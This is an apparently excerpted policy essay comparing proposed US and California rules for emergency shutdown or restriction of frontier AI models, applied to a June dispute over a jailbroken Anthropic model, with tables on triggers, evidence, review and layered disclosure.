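Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

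Anthropic has an obvious interest in making another order like June's difficult. Still, going to a judge first need not be slow, because federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side. Such an order normally lapses after 14 days. The damage threshold is a bigger problem. Baker Botts says that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill's test is future risk, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but they would struggle to show a judge that a three-day-old jailbreak could lead to one.

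California's expert panel wants state officials to be able to order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. The panel also wants the state to license independent auditors and revoke the licences of those who aren't independent or skilled enough, Jefferson Public Radio reports. These are recommendations, so legislators would still have to write the rules on evidence, notice and appeal. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

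The panel's trigger is a company's refusal to act. This would have been hard to apply in June, when Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw and a source close to Anthropic denied it. A law with this trigger should require officials to make the request in writing, stating the action they want and the deadline. Otherwise officials could describe a disagreement about the evidence as a refusal.

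Two other proposals deal with the June problem more directly. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues for a new review agency with its own emergency powers. Its response would depend on the danger:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the company would repair the model and monitor its use.
- If misuse gave attackers a moderate advantage, the company would limit access and keep more detailed logs.
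- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency would impose temporary restrictions and require a repair.
- An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

After a credible warning of an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to test the claim. It could then restrict the model temporarily, but it would need independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. The government would have the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

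In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation), Maldonado proposes a procedure based on how security researchers already report software flaws. Officials would describe the jailbreak to the company in confidence and give it a fixed period to repair the safeguards. They would go further only if the repair failed, and would first try to block the dangerous function or limit access. The company would get written notice and a right of appeal. Before restricting a hosted model, the government would also have to show that attackers could not get the same ability from open-weight or foreign models.

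Maldonado's last condition addresses the central issue in the June dispute. It would have required officials to try Amazon's tasks on other models before acting, which would probably have taken a day or two. However, she waives the requirement for gradual steps when there is a credible risk of catastrophe. Sacks called what the jailbreak unlocked a "cyber weapon", so officials would surely have claimed this exception. In a real emergency, they should be able to act before making the comparison, but they should then have to complete it within a few days or let the model return.

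Rasser's scale has a similar difficulty. Anthropic thought the case was the first kind, a narrow jailbreak, while the White House thought it was the third or fourth. Graded steps help only if someone both sides trust decides which one applies. A shared severity rating, such as the one Tom's Hardware described in November, would give that person a starting point.

Limiting access also lets officials choose who keeps the model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical in which officials quietly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect because the Commerce Department did not publish the list of organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June. The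 Federation of American Scientists wants published criteria for trusted partners, which a government could apply both before a release and when it restores access to a model.

In the table, a dash means that published accounts of the bill give no rule on that point.

| | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft bill | Rasser | Maldonado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | A credible, acute threat | A jailbreak the company fails to repair, or a credible risk of catastrophe |
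| Standard of evidence | — | Enough to persuade a federal judge | An independently confirmed finding | Proof that other models don't already offer the ability |
| Who tests | The NSA | Registered outside evaluators | A new agency and accredited evaluators | No particular body |
| Notice and chance to fix | The company carries out recommendations before release | — | 72-hour review; a repair may be enough | Confidential notice and a fixed time to repair |
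| Reasons, and who gets them | The company gets recommendations | The judge gets the government's case | Written decision, with unclassified findings | Written notice to the company |
| Review | — | A judge decides first | Courts | Appeal |
| Expiry | Release allowed if the government misses its deadline | — | Order lapses if the agency misses its deadline | Fixed timelines, length not given |
| Later publication | — | Developers publish reports on new models | Public and classified risk assessments | Ratings published, sensitive details protected |

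### Layered disclosure

Layered disclosure means each group sees the evidence it needs to check the decision as soon as that evidence can be shared safely. No proposal sets out a complete version, but existing proposals contain most of the parts. Maldonado would tell the company in confidence, and Rasser would require unclassified findings. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review, and a way for Congress to override a restriction. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would require companies to give qualified testers the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

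Combined with the ten-day hearing from the medical device rules, these parts could work as follows.

| Who | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The grounds, the exact prompts and answers, the government's tests, and any suspicious accounts it can safely be told about | Before the order if possible, otherwise with it |
| Cleared outside experts | All of this, plus intelligence relevant to the technical claim | Within 72 hours |
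| A judge | The experts' findings and any evidence withheld from the company | At a hearing within ten days |
| Congressional committees | The same material, plus the government's estimate of the harm and of what users would lose | Notice at once, briefing within ten days |
| The public | The model, the law used, the kind of harm feared, who loses access and when the order expires | The same day |
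| The public again | Test results and the reason for the outcome, without working prompts | When the restriction ends |
| The public again | A full technical account | Once the affected companies have repaired their models, or after about six months |

The company comes first because it has to repair the model and is most likely to notice if officials have misunderstood something. The experts are included because the company can't be neutral about its own product. The experts would need security clearances before any emergency, since clearances can take months to get.

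The judge matters most when officials can't show the company all their evidence. If the order is based partly on an intelligence report, an expert can say whether the technical claims make sense, but a judge can ask why the company may not see them. The judge could also appoint a cleared lawyer to argue the company's side in private. Congress's job is to find out whether officials use the power consistently across companies.

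The six-month limit is a rough guess, based on how far UK AISI found open-weight models trailing hosted ones. After that, keeping the details secret will often protect very little, because attackers can get similar help from a downloaded model. Officials could ask a judge to extend the limit if the technique still worked on other models.

### What would have changed in June

If these rules had been in force on Friday 12 June, Bessent and Lutnick could still have acted that day, but the letter to Anthropic would have had to describe the jailbreak. Anthropic already had Amazon's findings, but it would have learned whether the government's case rested on them alone. It could have sent officials its comparison with weaker models that weekend, while they were still deciding what to do, instead of publishing it 18 days later.

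The letter would also have needed separate grounds for Mythos 5, since the reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. If officials were worried that a China-linked group had access to Mythos, they would have had to tell Anthropic which accounts they suspected, or explain to a judge why they couldn't. If they wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, they would have had to say so and find a law that allowed it.

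A milder measure might have been enough over the weekend. Anthropic could probably have sent every request involving software code to Opus 4.8, which already answered the blocked ones. That would have annoyed programmers, and defenders would have lost Fable 5's help with repairs, but hospitals and researchers could have kept using Fable 5 for work that didn't involve code.

By Monday 15 June the outside experts would have tried Amazon's technique on harder flaws, at least briefly. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic could have restored full service on Tuesday and built its new classifier while the model was running. Even if the government had suspended the model over the weekend, users would have lost it for about four days instead of 19. If the technique did give access to the full abilities of Mythos, officials would have had good evidence for a longer restriction, and Anthropic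 would have had a much harder time calling the result minor.

If a hearing had been required within ten days, it would have taken place by 22 June, the day before Legion LegalTech sued. Customers could have told the judge how the shutdown was harming them. From the first day, foreign governments would have known when the order would expire if officials did not justify it again.

The 72-hour test provides most of the protection here. Rasser's 30-day limit on its own would have allowed officials to keep Fable 5 offline until at least 12 July, longer than they did. A deadline stops an order from lasting for months, but it does little for a hospital that needs the model this week.

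Better rules would not have removed the hostility between Anthropic and the administration. A secretary determined to punish a company could still choose friendly experts, exaggerate the estimated harm or issue a new order when the old one expired. But he would have to give reasons in writing to people who could check them, and a judge could compare the second order with the first. The rules also wouldn't determine how much risk officials should accept.

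### Delay and leaks

A law that requires a hearing first is open to a serious objection, which is that attackers won't wait for a procedure. The American device rules and the EU's both avoid this problem by allowing an emergency order before the hearing. Rasser is less clear, because he puts the temporary order after the 72-hour review but also mentions emergency orders for acute threats. A law should say plainly that officials can act during those three days, and what they need to know first.

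Three days is also very little time for testing. CAISI needed 22 days to assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking one specific claim, using results it already had from testing the model before its release, and that it has experience from more than 40 evaluations. That is convincing for a narrow question, such as whether weaker models can do the same tasks, but three days may not be enough to find out how far a technique extends. The experts might have to report that they don't know yet, and the judge would then have to decide whether the order should stay in force.

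A 60-day review before release uses up two months of the time defenders have before open-weight models catch up. They lose less of that time if they get the model during the review. Executive Order 14409 plans for early access by trusted partners, although it lets the government have the model first.

Leaks are harder to prevent, because every extra reader might pass on the jailbreak. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten readers and 39% with 50. This is a good reason to limit the prompts to very few people until the company has fixed the model. The judge and most members of Congress don't need them, since they can work from the experts' results.

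Another reason Maldonado wants strong confidentiality is that companies will report fewer flaws if their reports end up in the newspapers. She is probably right, but officials can use the same rules to hide their own mistakes, and the 132 blacked-out pages show that a promise of disclosure may mean little. Congress could list the facts that officials must always publish, such as the grounds for the order and its expiry date, and let them withhold other information only if it would help an attacker or expose a source.

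### Captured auditors and hidden licences

Outside experts are useful only if they are independent. On 3 December, the White House and six companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and try to have an independent board committee check its compliance by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor hired this way may be good at finding flaws, but the company can replace it the next year. California's panel suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies instead. Rasser proposes accrediting several competing evaluators and requiring people to wait before moving between the agency and the industry.

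The government can also capture the experts. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to designate the research centres that would check the NSA's work. These centres do not need Anthropic's money, but they depend on a department that had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and was fighting it in court. In a case like the one in June, Anthropic could reasonably object to them, just as officials objected to the reviewer Anthropic had chosen.

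A withdrawal procedure could borrow from commercial arbitration, where each side picks one expert from a list that both accepted before the dispute, and those two choose a third. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by law and put CAISI in charge of evaluation. CAISI could run the tests and the three experts could check them, but CAISI would need much more money and independence than it has now.

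Free-market critics fear that any such procedure would turn into a licence to publish software. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks the United States already has one, citing GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched widely only when officials agreed. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice. Since the threshold is classified, a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by asking the government. A company that takes part may also gain an advantage, because officials help decide who gets early access.

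The American AI Security Act would come close to requiring a licence, because a company would generally need to satisfy the NSA before release. Rasser also wants a mandatory review, and argues that a delay companies can plan for is cheaper than a sudden shutdown. He may be right for the largest developers. A review would hurt a small company more, because it has less money to cover 30 days without sales. Limiting the rules to companies with very large AI revenues or research budgets, as Anthropic's framework does, would avoid this.

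A government can have the power to withdraw a product without first having to approve it. Most toys and kettles reach American shops without government approval, but if one is imminently dangerous, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a federal court to have it seized. Consumer goods are a better comparison here than medical devices or aircraft, because regulators approve airliners and many devices before anyone can sell them.

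For AI models, the difference between withdrawal after release and approval before it could disappear if companies feared the power to withdraw. A developer that doesn't know what might lead to a withdrawal will ask officials for informal approval before every launch, even if the law doesn't require it. It has less reason to ask if it knows what officials must prove, how soon they must prove it and who will check.
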